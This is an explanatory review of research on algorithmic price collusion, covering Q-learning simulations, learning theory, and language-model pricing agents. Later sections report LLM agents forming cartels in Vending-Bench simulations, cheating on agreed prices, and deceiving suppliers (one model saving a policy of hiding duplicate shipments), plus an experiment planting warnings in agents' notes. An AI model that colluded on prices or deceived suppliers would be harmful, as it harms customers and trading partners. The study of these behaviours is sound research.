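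To see what kept prices high, the researchers waited until both sellers had finished learning, then forced one to cut its price for a single period while the other kept following its learned strategy. When the two sellers had settled on the same price, it was most often 1.78. In those sessions, the rival responded by cutting its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.55, regardless of the size of the forced cut. Both sellers then raised their prices gradually and were usually back at the old level after 5 to 7 periods. In the online appendix, Calvano and colleagues report that the seller forced to cut its price ended up worse off in 94% of all sessions. Where both sellers had been charging the same price, that seller typically lost 3% to 4% of its discounted profits.

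Small cuts provide the best evidence that the rival was punishing the seller that cut its price. After one seller was forced to cut from 1.78 to 1.74, both dropped to about 1.55 in the next period. Prices would have risen if they were just drifting back to their usual level. The seller that had been forced to cut also lowered its price again before it had seen any response from its rival, as though it had learned to expect one.

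A seller that remembers only one period can take part in a punishment lasting several periods because it can tell from the previous period's prices how far the punishment has gone. After each pair of low prices, both sellers choose a slightly higher pair, until they return to the prices they charged before the punishment. In 92% of sessions, the sellers eventually returned to their long-run prices from all 225 possible pairs of prices.

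None of the sellers learned grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues explain that sellers experiment at random while they learn, so under grim trigger one of them would soon have set off a permanent price war by accident. Strategies that let prices recover were better suited to this experimentation.

### Removing memory and patience

If the threat of punishment keeps prices high, prices should fall when sellers cannot punish or do not care about the future. Calvano and colleagues tested both conditions.

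Sellers with no recall had an average profit gain of 18.5%. This is close to competition, since rounding alone could account for about 12%. But besides removing memory, the researchers set δ to 0, made the sellers learn faster and reduced their experimentation. In theory, δ does not affect the best strategy of a seller without memory, but it does affect how quickly Q-learning agents learn, as the researchers note when they discuss patience.

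When the sellers had one period of recall but became less patient, the profit gain fell smoothly, from over 80% to 16% at a discount factor (δ) of 0.35. This broadly fits the theory. A seller that undercuts the monopoly price by the most profitable amount earns about 0.41 in that period, compared with 0.34 if both sellers collude and 0.22 if both compete. Grim trigger can therefore sustain collusion only if δ is at least about 0.4. The threshold is below 0.5 because the products differ, so a seller that undercuts does not win every customer.

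The fit is not perfect, because the profit gain started to fall well before δ reached 0.4 and rose slightly when δ fell below 0.35. The researchers think this rise comes from the effect of δ on learning. They also found that the profit gain was larger under learning settings that produced harsher punishments (a correlation of 0.76). That supports their explanation that punishment sustains high prices, although learning settings that help sellers find a high price might also help them learn to punish.

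### More sellers and longer recall

The appendix also reports experiments with more sellers and two periods of memory. The table's third column shows how often being forced to cut its price left a seller worse off.

| | Profit gain | Cut was unprofitable | Length of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers, one period of recall | 85% | 94% | 5.7 periods |
| Three sellers, one period of recall | 64% | 88% | 11.7 periods |
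| Four sellers, one period of recall | 56% | 90% | 18.4 periods |
| Two sellers, two periods of recall | 57% | 44% | 24.0 periods |

Collusion declined as the number of sellers grew but did not disappear. Calvano and colleagues compare this with laboratory experiments on people. Earlier experiments often found tacit collusion between two sellers, rarely among three and almost never among four, though some later ones found more collusion in these larger groups.

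Impatience is unlikely to explain the decline among the algorithms. For sellers of identical products, the thresholds are 0.67 with three sellers and 0.75 with four, well below the discount factor of 0.95 used here. Larger markets are also harder to learn, because the Q-table grows to about 50,000 cells with three sellers and 759,000 with four. When the researchers gave three sellers more time to experiment and a lower learning rate, the profit gain rose from 64% to 75%.

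With two periods of recall instead of one, the profit gain fell and more than half of the forced price cuts became profitable, which does not fit well with the idea that more memory means more collusion. The rival responded to a cut by lowering its price by 3% on average, compared with 13% when it had one period of recall. Calvano and colleagues attribute these results to the larger Q-table and say that more experimentation restores some of the lost profit gain. But the table was no larger than in the market with four sellers, where 90% of cuts were still unprofitable, so its size may not be the whole explanation.

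Siegieda (2026), in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, found a more favourable effect of memory. Two Q-learning sellers of identical products took turns choosing from seven prices. One seller always remembered one period, and the other remembered zero, one or two. Siegieda ran 1,000 simulations of each combination.

| Recall of the second seller | Runs that settled at the monopoly price | Runs with price cycles |
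|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 0% |
| 1 period | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| 2 periods | 51.2% | 5.0% |

Siegieda concludes that unequal memories stabilise collusion, because both unequal combinations had fewer price cycles than the equal one. That is misleading for the combination in which one seller had no recall. In 74% of those runs, the two sellers settled on a price that earned them 0.069 each per period, barely more than the competitive benchmark of 0.061. A monopoly price would have earned them 0.125 each.

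These results are broadly compatible with those of Calvano and colleagues because the two studies count periods of recall differently. In Siegieda's market, a seller with one period of recall saw only its rival's last price, and a seller with two also saw its own. Calvano and colleagues counted both sellers' last prices as one period. Siegieda's two periods, which required a table of only 343 cells, are therefore roughly equivalent to their one. Together, the experiments suggest that simple sellers collude more when they can see both of the latest prices, but neither shows that older prices help them.

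### Changes in demand and competition

Calvano and colleagues also made the market less predictable. Random changes in demand reduced the profit gain from 85% to 70% at most. The profit gain fell further, to below 60%, when a third seller entered and left at random, and a forced price cut was then profitable in more than half of the sessions.

Even when demand was random, the sellers could see each other's prices, so unlike the firms in Green and Porter's model, they never had to distinguish cheating from low demand. The researchers acknowledge that a related problem could arise if one seller's costs changed temporarily without its rival knowing. The rival could not tell whether a price cut was an attempt to take its customers or a response to lower costs. Punishing an innocent cut would reduce profits, but ignoring every cut would invite cheating.

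### From possible to selected

The folk theorem shows only that collusion is possible, because permanent competition is an equilibrium too. Ivaldi and colleagues wrote in 2003 that theory could identify the possible equilibria, including collusive ones, but could not predict which would emerge. Anyone who argues that memory will lead to collusion also has to explain why sellers would end up in a collusive equilibrium.

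In the experiments by Calvano and colleagues, the algorithms usually learned to collude. This was true even when the researchers initialized the Q-tables with values calculated as if a rival would always charge the competitive price, and the profit gain was still 73%. But simulations cannot show whether other learning methods would have the same tendency, or why.

Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, prove a result about selection for a particular learning rule. Their sellers choose quantities instead of prices, and lower output raises the market price. Each seller can recall the last L public signals, which show how much every firm produced, with some error. Learning happens in long blocks of play called epochs:

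1. Each seller follows a fixed strategy for the whole epoch and collects data on its rivals.
2. At the end, it may test whether its beliefs about their strategies fit the data.
3. If the beliefs fail the test, it draws new ones at random. If they pass, it usually keeps them, but occasionally draws new ones anyway.
4. It adopts a strategy that is close to the best reply to its current beliefs.

Even when a seller's beliefs have passed the test, the seller replaces them with probability ξ^f(V), where ξ is a small number, V is the discounted profit the seller expects and f is an increasing function. Sellers that expect higher profits therefore experiment less.

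Suppose f(V) = V, and each seller's V is 1 in a competitive equilibrium and 2 in a collusive one. If ξ is 0.01, then after passing its test, a seller experiments 1% of the time under competition and 0.01% of the time under collusion. Competition is therefore about 100 times as likely to break down after any given test. If ξ is 0.001, it is about 1,000 times as likely. As ξ approaches zero, the sellers spend almost all their time in the equilibrium they are least likely to abandon.

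The seller with the lowest expected profit is the most likely to disturb an equilibrium. Wang and Wu prove that, when every seller uses the same f, learning selects the approximate equilibria in which the worst-off seller's expected profit is highest. These equilibria are "stochastically stable", meaning that the sellers still spend a positive share of their time in them as experiments and testing errors become vanishingly rare.

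Sellers that can recall L + 1 signals can ignore the oldest one and behave exactly as they would with L. Every equilibrium available with L signals is therefore still available with L + 1, and there may be new ones. Adding equilibria cannot worsen the best outcome available to the worst-off seller. This is why Wang and Wu find that longer recall "weakly" increases collusion, meaning that it either increases collusion or leaves it unchanged.

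They measure this with a collusion index, which is 0 when the worst-off seller earns the lowest profit in the competitive equilibrium and 1 when it earns the highest average profit the sellers could achieve together. The result holds exactly for the profits sellers expect. Actual profits could fall slightly with longer recall because sellers' beliefs are not perfectly accurate, but the possible fall shrinks as the test becomes stricter.

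Wang and Wu also show when the selected outcome must be collusive. If the sellers are patient enough, their signals accurate enough and their recall long enough, every stochastically stable outcome has an index above zero under suitable learning settings. If the sellers have identical costs and can maximise their joint profit by producing equal amounts, the index can get arbitrarily close to 1.

Sellers must remember cheating for long enough to impose a punishment that outweighs the gain from it. In the earlier example with five identical sellers, a cheat gains 80% of the monopoly profit once and loses 20% in each period of competitive pricing. Even if the cheat is extremely patient, a temporary punishment must last at least five periods to deter it, and the sellers must remember the offence for that long. With two sellers, two periods are enough. Sellers could use fewer periods of recall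 if their prices showed how far the punishment had gone, as they did for Calvano and colleagues' algorithms.

### How much the selection result assumes

Wang and Wu make six main assumptions:

- Small changes in a rival's strategy have only small effects on a seller's profits.
- The sellers reply almost optimally to their beliefs, and hold those beliefs precisely enough.
- Their data cover every situation they might face. In the repeated market, they achieve this by restarting the game many times with an empty history.
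- The signals contain enough information to distinguish one rival strategy from another.
- A single seller can always adopt beliefs that change its behaviour enough to make everyone's beliefs fail the test. This lets the sellers escape from any equilibrium.
- Errors in the test are much rarer than deliberate experiments.

The sellers also need to know how their profits depend on everyone's output, and they have to begin and end their epochs together. Wang and Wu acknowledge that this need for coordination limits their method's practical use, as does the rapid growth in the number of possible histories as recall lengthens. Competing firms that arranged to restart their market together would already be coordinating, so the result is weak evidence that independent firms would come to collude on their own.

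The theorem also depends heavily on its learning rule, which makes satisfied sellers experiment less and so favours profitable equilibria from the start. Real pricing software could plausibly behave this way, since a firm has less reason to change a program that is making money. But the Q-learning sellers studied by Calvano and colleagues experimented on a fixed schedule, whatever they earned, so the theorem does not explain why they colluded.

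The difference in learning also explains why longer recall reduced collusion in the simulations, although in the theory it can never reduce the selected level of collusion. In Wang and Wu's theory, each epoch lasts as long as the sellers need to test their beliefs about every history. Calvano and colleagues kept the same experimentation schedule when they doubled the recall length in their simulations, so their sellers had far less experience of each situation, and a seller needs enough experience to learn how to use older prices to collude.

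## What pricing agents built on language models do with their history

A language-model agent starts with what it learned about pricing from human writing, so it needs far less practice than a Q-learning agent. In experiments by Fish and colleagues, pairs of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 reached high prices within 300 periods, while the algorithms that Calvano and colleagues tested took 850,000 periods on average to settle. The language-model agents also had an exact record of the last 100 periods and notes in their own words, and these two kinds of memory may affect prices differently.

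### Prices under two sets of instructions

The market used the same demand formula as Calvano and colleagues, but the agents did not know it. They could not message each other, and the prompt did not mention that the rival was a computer program. The researchers told every agent to maximise long-run profit and explore different prices, and compared two versions of the remaining instructions. The "profit prompt" warned the agent not to undermine profitability. The "undercutting prompt" suggested trying risky or aggressive options and added that pricing below the competitor typically leads to more sales.

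Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times, and in both, average prices over the last 50 periods were above the competitive level. Sellers with the profit prompt charged substantially more than those with the undercutting prompt, and sometimes more than a monopolist would. Their profits were close to the monopoly level. The table shows average results for the undercutting prompt and for two later experiments, with profit gains calculated from average profits.

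| | Price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 0% |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 1.69 | 55% |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt with discounting | 1.69 | 52% |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 1.79 | 43% |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 100% |

When the researchers asked fresh agents with the profit prompt whether a seller typically sells more by undercutting a competitor, the agents said yes all 20 times, so the undercutting prompt did not lower prices by telling them something new. Prices also stayed above the competitive level when demand varied at random, when one seller had a better product and when the two sellers had different prompts.

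GPT-4 priced well when it had no competitor, which makes incompetence a less likely explanation for high prices. In three trial runs as a monopolist, it came close to the best price within 100 periods, then earned 99% of the maximum profit in 96% of the remaining periods. Competing is harder, though, because the best price changes whenever the rival's does.

In the experiment with discounting, the prompt told agents that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". The theory of repeated games predicts less collusion among impatient sellers, but prices hardly changed. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because the instruction is true of any discount factor below 1, and grim trigger can sustain collusion in this market when the discount factor is about 0.4 or higher. The wording may also have unexpectedly made the agents think more about the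 future, as Fish and colleagues speculate. The agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars as those written under the ordinary undercutting prompt.

The researchers tested GPT-5.2 in February 2026, two years after the main experiment. Its average price of 1.79 was well above the competitive level, but its profit gain was only 43%. If both sellers had always charged 1.79, the gain would have been about 89%, so prices must have varied a great deal between sellers, periods or runs. In other work, Fish and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini models set high prices to varying degrees.

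### Planting a warning in an agent's notes

Each agent kept its plans and insights in separate files. Fish and colleagues split the plans from the 42 main runs into 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and a comparison with sample sentences suggested that 221 of these were about avoiding one. About 60% of those 221 came from agents given the profit prompt, and these agents also charged higher prices.

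The researchers tested whether such notes affect prices by returning to an early period of a finished run and replacing the agent's plans with one of three warnings about price wars. They also erased its insights, which might have contradicted the warning, and then asked the agent for a new price. One warning advised the agent to "avoid constantly undercutting the competitor prices to protect profit margins". The researchers tried each warning on both sellers in all 42 runs, at every period from 2 to 13, which gave 3,024 new prices to compare with the originals.

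The warnings raised prices by 0.039 on average, or about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. When the researchers planted advice to undercut instead, prices fell by 0.038.

This is good evidence that an agent's notes affect the prices it sets. The model, its instructions and the price history were the same as in the original run, so the average difference must come from the new notes or from erasing the insights. Erasing the insights could explain part of the difference but not all of it, because the researchers erased them in both experiments, and prices rose in one and fell in the other.

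The experiment with planted sentences is much weaker evidence that fear of retaliation keeps prices high in ordinary runs. The sentences advised agents not to undercut, and an agent might follow that advice whether or not it expects to be punished. Agents also rarely wrote such sentences themselves. Fish and colleagues reply that the planted sentences had a smaller effect on agents with the profit prompt (0.020) than on those with the undercutting prompt (0.058). They take this as a sign that agents with the profit prompt were already inclined to avoid price wars, even when they did not write about them. But if those agents were already charging more, the effect could also be smaller because their prices had less room to rise.

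The warnings did not record anything the rival had done, either. An agent could write "avoid a price war" in the first period, using only what it had learned in training. The experiment therefore shows that written plans can raise prices, but not that remembering a rival's behaviour does. The researchers also measured only the next price, when the agents had seen at most 12 periods. The effect could have grown or disappeared later in the run.

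Written memory may also keep prices high in a simpler way. In many of the other notes, the agent finds a price that seems to work and tells itself to keep it. In period 191 of one run, an agent with the profit prompt planned to keep its price between $2.30 and $2.40 because profits there had been steady. Its cost must have been $1, because the costs in the experiment's other versions were $3.20 and $10, both above that price, so it was charging well above the monopoly price of $1.92. If its rival was doing the same, each was earning about what it would have under full competition. A note like this can keep prices high without any threat, even when lower prices would benefit both sellers.

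Fish and colleagues sorted all the plans by topic and found that agents with the profit prompt wrote relatively more about sustaining prices and reacting to the competitor, while agents with the undercutting prompt wrote more about undercutting and exploring. Agents with the profit prompt were also more likely to plan ways of reducing production costs, which they could not change.

### How sellers respond to a rival's last price

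Fish and colleagues also looked for signs of reward and punishment in the prices themselves. They used a regression to estimate how a seller's price in one period depended on both sellers' prices in the period before:

price now = constant + γ × own last price + λ × rival's last price + error.

The constant can differ by seller and run. A positive λ means a seller tends to charge less after its rival does. A positive γ means the seller's own prices tend to persist, so its response fades over several periods. The researchers used only periods 101 to 300, when every agent could see a full 100 periods of history.

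| | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Own last price (γ) | 0.484 | 0.280 |
| Rival's last price (λ) | 0.103 | 0.022 |

All the estimates are positive, although the 0.022 is only marginally significant. Sellers with the profit prompt reacted more strongly to their rivals and took longer to return to their usual prices. Fish and colleagues describe this as consistent with a reward-punishment strategy, which is fair, but it is also consistent with ordinary competition. When a rival cuts its price, a seller that cares only about the current period will usually want to cut its own price too. In this market, its most profitable price changes by

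q₁q₂/(1 − q₁)

for each unit change in the rival's price, where q₁ and q₂ are the quantities the two firms sell. At the competitive price both are about 0.47, so the seller should cut its price by about 0.42 for each unit that its rival cuts. Both estimates of λ are far below this, so the regression alone cannot show that the agents were punishing each other.

The average response is also too weak to deter a price cut. Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price and one cuts its price by 0.10 for one period, which raises its profit by about 0.043. Under the estimates for the profit prompt, the rival then cuts its price by about 0.01, and that cut shrinks by roughly half each period. The rival's response reduces the first seller's profit by only about 0.01 in total. An agent might punish a large or deliberate cut more harshly than the small price changes of an ordinary run, but the regression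 can't show whether it would. Calvano and colleagues had better evidence of punishment because they forced one seller to cut its price and then observed how the other responded.

### Removing the notes

Fish and colleagues always showed the pricing agents up to 100 past periods, so they did not test whether a shorter or longer window would change prices. They removed the notes only for monopolists, with 12 runs of each version.

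| Notes erased between periods | Runs that settled at the monopoly price |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Insights only | 12 |
| Plans only | 11 |
| Both | 6 |

In the last version, called "No Memory", the agent could still see its own prices, sales and profits for the last 100 periods. Notes evidently helped GPT-4 find a good price even when the prompt already contained the data it needed, and either file alone was nearly enough.

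The effect of removing notes from two competing sellers is hard to predict. Without notes, they might fail to find a high price that suits them both, but they might also fail to notice that a price cut would be profitable. If notes mainly help an agent understand the market, removing them could make its prices more erratic but no more competitive.

### Auctions, output and divided markets

Fish and colleagues found a similar pattern when their agents bid in auctions. Two bidders valued an item equally, and the higher bidder won and paid its bid. In a competitive equilibrium, both bid the full value and make no profit. Each agent could see the last 100 rounds and its own notes, as in the pricing experiments. When the prompt reminded agents that lower bids mean higher profits, each earned 11.5% of the item's value per round on average, which implies that the auctioneer received about 77% of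 the value. When the prompt reminded them that higher bids win more often, they earned almost nothing. Both groups had the same kind of memory, so memory alone did not produce the low bids.

In a Cournot market, firms choose quantities instead of prices, as in Wang and Wu's theory. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, gave language-model agents this choice and also let them invest in reducing their costs. The agents saw their own past decisions, total output, prices and profits, but did not know the exact rules of the market. When they played each other, they produced less than the competitive amount, and the price sometimes reached 200% of the competitive price. (The abstract gives the figure as 200% above it, which would be three times the competitive price instead of twice.)

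Deshpande and Jacobson argue that these agents, especially those using GPT-4, were not simply bad at the task. The agents made near-optimal decisions against scripted firms, including firms that always chose the best reply to recent conditions. Their investment decisions were closer to optimal than their output decisions, although both affected profit. This makes incompetence a less likely explanation for their low output, but a scripted firm is easier to predict than another language-model agent. Low output alone also does not show that the agents would punish a rival for producing more.

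Firms that sell several products can collude by dividing the market between them. In 2024 Ryan Lin and colleagues found that language-model agents in a Cournot market with several goods could come to dominate particular goods without being told to collude.

A simple example shows why dividing a market pays. Suppose two firms can each make two goods at no cost, and the price of each good is 1 minus its total output. If they compete in both, each firm produces 1/3 of a unit of each good and earns 2/9, or about 0.22, in total. If each takes one good and leaves the other to its rival, each produces 1/2 and earns 0.25. A firm that also enters its rival's market can earn another 1/16, or about 0.06, until the rival responds. If the response is permanent competition in both markets, staying out is worthwhile when

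δ ≥ 0.0625/(0.3125 − 0.2222) ≈ 0.69.

To keep such an arrangement going, each firm needs to remember only which good is its own and whether the other has entered its market, which would fit in one line of an agent's notes. Entry is easier to see than a small price cut.

### Agents that can agree on a price

When agents can send each other messages, some openly propose a deal, which is explicit collusion. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* quotes messages between sellers in simulated auctions. A seller running on DeepSeek R1 proposed a minimum price of $70 "to protect profits", and another message assigned three sellers prices of $67, $68 and $68 for the round. These examples got the highest possible score for illegality, so they are extreme cases and don't show how often agents behave this way.

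The company Andon Labs has tested agents in much longer business simulations. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, with tools for taking notes and setting reminders. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. They may trade or cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the Arena and that the price of bottled water rose to $3. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models did. The company's later *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a match in which Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate price collusion. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

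One match from the summer of 2026 shows how such a deal can fail. Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 could email each other under human names. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian article *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (2026) reports that the agents were paying $1.50 a bottle for water and agreed to charge at least $2.15. GPT-5.6 Sol then charged $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused it of manipulation and matched its price. GPT-5.6 Sol responded by asking the simulation's management to punish Opus 5 for breaking the agreement.

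This is close to the textbook case of identical products, in which a slightly lower price wins every customer. Opus 5 had the agreement in writing and detected the cheating within a day, but this did not stop GPT-5.6 Sol from cheating. Matching a price of $2.14 was also a very mild punishment, because both sellers kept nearly the profit margin they had agreed on.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, whereas the newer Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. Opus 5.5's rivals in its four games, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, did not collude either. Opus 5.5's repeated refusals suggest that the model itself had changed, although the lack of cartels could partly reflect the choice of opponents, since a cartel needs a willing partner. Both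 Opus models could keep notes for a simulated year, so the difference between them probably comes from training, not memory.

All three newer models behaved well on prices but deceived their suppliers. Grok 4.7 also saved a policy of hiding duplicate shipments to its notes, where it could read the policy again on later days.

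## The case that memory is not what keeps prices high

Some economists doubt that memory explains high prices, even among pricing algorithms much simpler than language models. A seller that cannot see past prices cannot punish a rival for a price cut. If such sellers also charge high prices, high prices do not prove collusion, and sellers with memory may charge high prices for reasons unrelated to memory.

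"No memory" has a narrow meaning in this debate. A memoryless Q-learning agent keeps one estimate for each price it can charge and usually picks the price with the highest estimate. The estimates summarise its past profits, so the past still affects it. But it cannot follow a rule that sets one price if a rival has just cut its price and another if the rival has not.

In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accept part of the criticism. They call collusion genuine when a scheme of reward and punishment sustains high prices, and spurious when the algorithms have failed to discover that undercutting would be profitable. They report that learning algorithms sometimes reach high prices even in markets where collusion is impossible by design.

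### Too little experimentation

A Q-learning agent normally learns only about the price it has just charged. Suppose a seller has 15 possible prices and experiments once every 1,000 periods, choosing a price at random. It then tries any particular price about once every 15,000 periods, and each trial corrects the estimate only slightly. If the seller last tried a low price when its rival was also charging one, it may go on underestimating that price for a very long time. Experimentation also usually declines over time, so it may end before the seller corrects its estimate.

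Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied algorithms that buy and sell a storable good, with an application to batteries. The algorithms quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, and the researchers argue that poor exploration, rather than sophistication, could be the cause. *Collusion by mistake*, by Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov, later found in simulations that some more sophisticated algorithms exploited the seemingly collusive ones. If that holds in real markets, better algorithms could lower prices.

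John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes tested a remedy for high prices in simulations of memoryless sellers with identical products. When each seller updated only its profit estimate for the price it had charged, prices stayed high. When it also updated its estimates for every other price, by calculating what each would have earned against its rival's actual price, prices became competitive. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, reply that the sellers in this study explored mechanically, and that sellers that update one price at a time do learn genuinely collusive strategies if they explore at random.

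### Estimates that rise and fall together

Random experiments may not be enough if both sellers make the same errors at the same time. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call this "spontaneous coupling". In one of their examples, two sellers, A and B, have no costs and can each charge either 2 or 0.5. The number of units customers buy is 3 minus the lower price. They buy from the cheaper seller, or equally from both if the prices match. The table shows A's profit, then B's.

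| | B charges 2 | B charges 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 2** | 1, 1 | 0, 1.25 |
| **A charges 0.5** | 1.25, 0 | 0.625, 0.625 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each seller earns more by charging 0.5 whatever the other does. Suppose neither seller has memory or cares about future profits, and each has a learning rate of 0.1. After each period, each seller updates its estimate for the price it charged to 90% of the old estimate plus 10% of the profit. Both sellers start with an estimate of 1 for the high price and 0.95 for the low one. In period 1, A tries the low price as an experiment. After that, both always choose the price with the higher estimate.

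| Period | A's price | B's price | A's estimates (high, low) | B's estimates (high, low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1.00, 0.95 | 1.00, 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.00, 0.98 | 0.90, 0.95 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.90, 0.98 | 0.90, 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90, 0.94 | 0.90, 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90, 0.91 | 0.90, 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90, 0.88 | 0.90, 0.88 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.91, 0.88 | 0.91, 0.88 |

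B cut its price because the high price had just earned it nothing. Both sellers then lowered their estimates of what the low price would earn, while their estimates for the high price did not change. They returned to the high price together, so neither learned how much it would lose by charging that price alone. An outside observer could mistake this sequence for a short price war followed by a truce.

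Banchio and Mantegazza analysed the same process mathematically in a game where two players each decide whether to put $2 into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Keeping the money is always better for the individual. But if the players start with similar estimates that are favourable enough to cooperation, they can end up cooperating at least half the time, provided that they experiment with a probability below

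1 − √((2 − g)/g).

At g = 1.8 this threshold is 67%, while studies of Q-learning typically use 10% or less. The analysis treats learning as a smooth process with very small steps and assumes the players' estimates start identical. Cooperation disappears if the players learn equally fast about both actions, which explains why updating every estimate made prices competitive in the simulations by Asker and colleagues.

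Banchio and Mantegazza consider spontaneous coupling a form of collusion because its outcomes can look just like those of a punishment scheme. Under the definition Calvano and colleagues use, it is spurious collusion.

### Why these prices collapse, and how slowly

The high price in the worked example does not last. Suppose A experiments with the low price once every 100 periods and B never experiments. A's next three experiments do not disturb the high price, because B's estimate for it falls only to 0.90, still above B's estimate of 0.88 for the low price. But each experiment raises A's estimate for the low price, and the fourth pushes it above 1. A then switches to the low price. From then on, each seller returns to the high price only while the other is charging the low one, so it earns nothing and lowers its estimate for the high price again. After about 50 periods, both estimates for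 the high price are below 0.625, which is what the low price earns when both charge it. The high price has lasted about 400 periods, apart from the brief price war at the start.

Recovery is much harder than collapse. A seller that tries the high price alone earns nothing, so both would have to try it in the same period. If each does so independently once in 1,000 periods, both will do so together once in a million periods.

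*Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) proves a general version of this result for games in which the seller with the lower price takes the whole market. If memoryless sellers never experiment, they can settle permanently on any price. If they keep experimenting, even rarely, a series of single experiments can always lead them from a high price to the competitive one, but leaving the competitive price takes at least two experiments at once. The share of time they spend away from the competitive price therefore shrinks to zero as experiments become rarer.

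Prices rebound at times on the way down because sellers tend to overestimate the value of low prices. When a patient seller tries a price, it moves its estimate of that price's value towards the profit it has just made plus the discounted value of its best price. Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.9 and the best price seems to earn 1 per period for ever, which is worth 10. Trying a price that earns only 0.1 then pulls that price's estimate towards 0.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1, although charging it for ever would be worth only 1. Sellers who undercut each other eventually reach one of these overestimated prices, earn less than they estimated and jump back to a higher price. Each round of undercutting lowers the estimates, but new experiments with unprofitable prices raise them again.

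Xu and Zhao compare this to a random walk towards the competitive price, in which each experiment may move the sellers a step forwards or backwards. If the walk is 20 steps long and each experiment has a 30% chance of a step forwards and a 20% chance of a step backwards, the sellers need about 180 experiments on average to reach the competitive price. If the two chances are reversed, they need about 99,500. In their simulations, stopping even one seller from experimenting with unprofitable prices made prices collapse within a reasonable time. They also note that prices become competitive when a new seller experiments against an established one that has stopped.

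Spurious high prices collapsed much more slowly when sellers had higher discount factors, meaning they were more patient. This weakens one argument for genuine collusion, that prices in the experiments by Calvano and colleagues fell as sellers became less patient, because patience can keep prices high without any threat of punishment. The result also makes their no-memory control less informative, because those sellers had a discount factor of 0, at which spurious high prices collapse soonest. The comparison is not exact, since their sellers offered different products and a price cut did not win the whole market.

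Xu and Zhao also found that spontaneous coupling is more fragile than Banchio and Mantegazza's analysis implies. In the shared-pool game, the theory predicts more cooperation when players experiment less. But when Xu and Zhao lowered the experimentation rate from 10% to 0.001%, cooperation fell for values of g up to 1.6. They attribute the gap to the theory's assumption of very small learning steps, under which players with identical estimates keep identical estimates forever. With larger steps, chance differences accumulate until both players defect.

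### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) argue in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that high prices can arise without threats or mistakes, whereas sceptics and their critics mostly agree that high prices come from one or the other. In their model, two sellers have no costs, customers will pay up to 1, and the cheaper seller gets every sale. The first seller uses a "no-regret" algorithm, which guarantees that its long-run average profit is at least what the best single price would have earned in hindsight. The second seller draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution, regardless of what the first one does.

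Suppose the second seller is equally likely to charge any price between 0 and 1. If the first seller charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 0.5, so the first seller learns to charge 0.5 and earns 0.25 on average. The second seller makes the sale whenever its price is below 0.5, and earns 0.125 on average. Customers pay 0.375 on average, although competition would have pushed the price close to zero.

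A better choice of distribution raises the average price to about 2/e, or 0.74, with each seller earning about half of that. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculated this figure numerically, and the minimum they could prove is much smaller. They also proved that neither seller can gain much by switching algorithms if the first seller meets a stricter standard called no swap regret, which means that it could not have earned more by replacing every use of one price with another.

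The result shows that sellers can keep prices high without a programmed threat, but memory still has a role. If the second seller consistently undercut the first, the first would notice and lower its prices too, which makes undercutting unprofitable. The first seller is only adapting to its market, but its record of the rival's prices deters price cuts much as a threat would.

Prices become competitive if both sellers use common no-regret algorithms that respond to the rival's average past behaviour. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) adds that high prices cannot persist if both sellers have no swap regret (also called calibrated regret). A regulator who audited both sellers would therefore catch the one with the fixed distribution, even though it makes no threats.

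### Tests for genuine collusion

Researchers can test for punishment by forcing one seller to cut its price and watching the other, but they must first stop the sellers from learning. In the worked example, B cut its price straight after A did, but only because its estimates had changed. With its estimates frozen, B would have kept charging 2. The sellers that Calvano and colleagues tested in 2020 had finished learning and still responded to a cut by lowering their prices, which is strong evidence that they had learned to punish.

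Another test is whether each seller's strategy is the best reply to the other's. The sellers in the worked example fail it while they charge 2, because either could earn 1.25 instead of 1 by undercutting a rival that does not respond. In the 2020 experiments, both sellers passed in about half the sessions, and in the others they were usually close to passing. A seller that punishes price cuts can make a high price its rival's best reply, which a memoryless seller cannot do in this kind of market.

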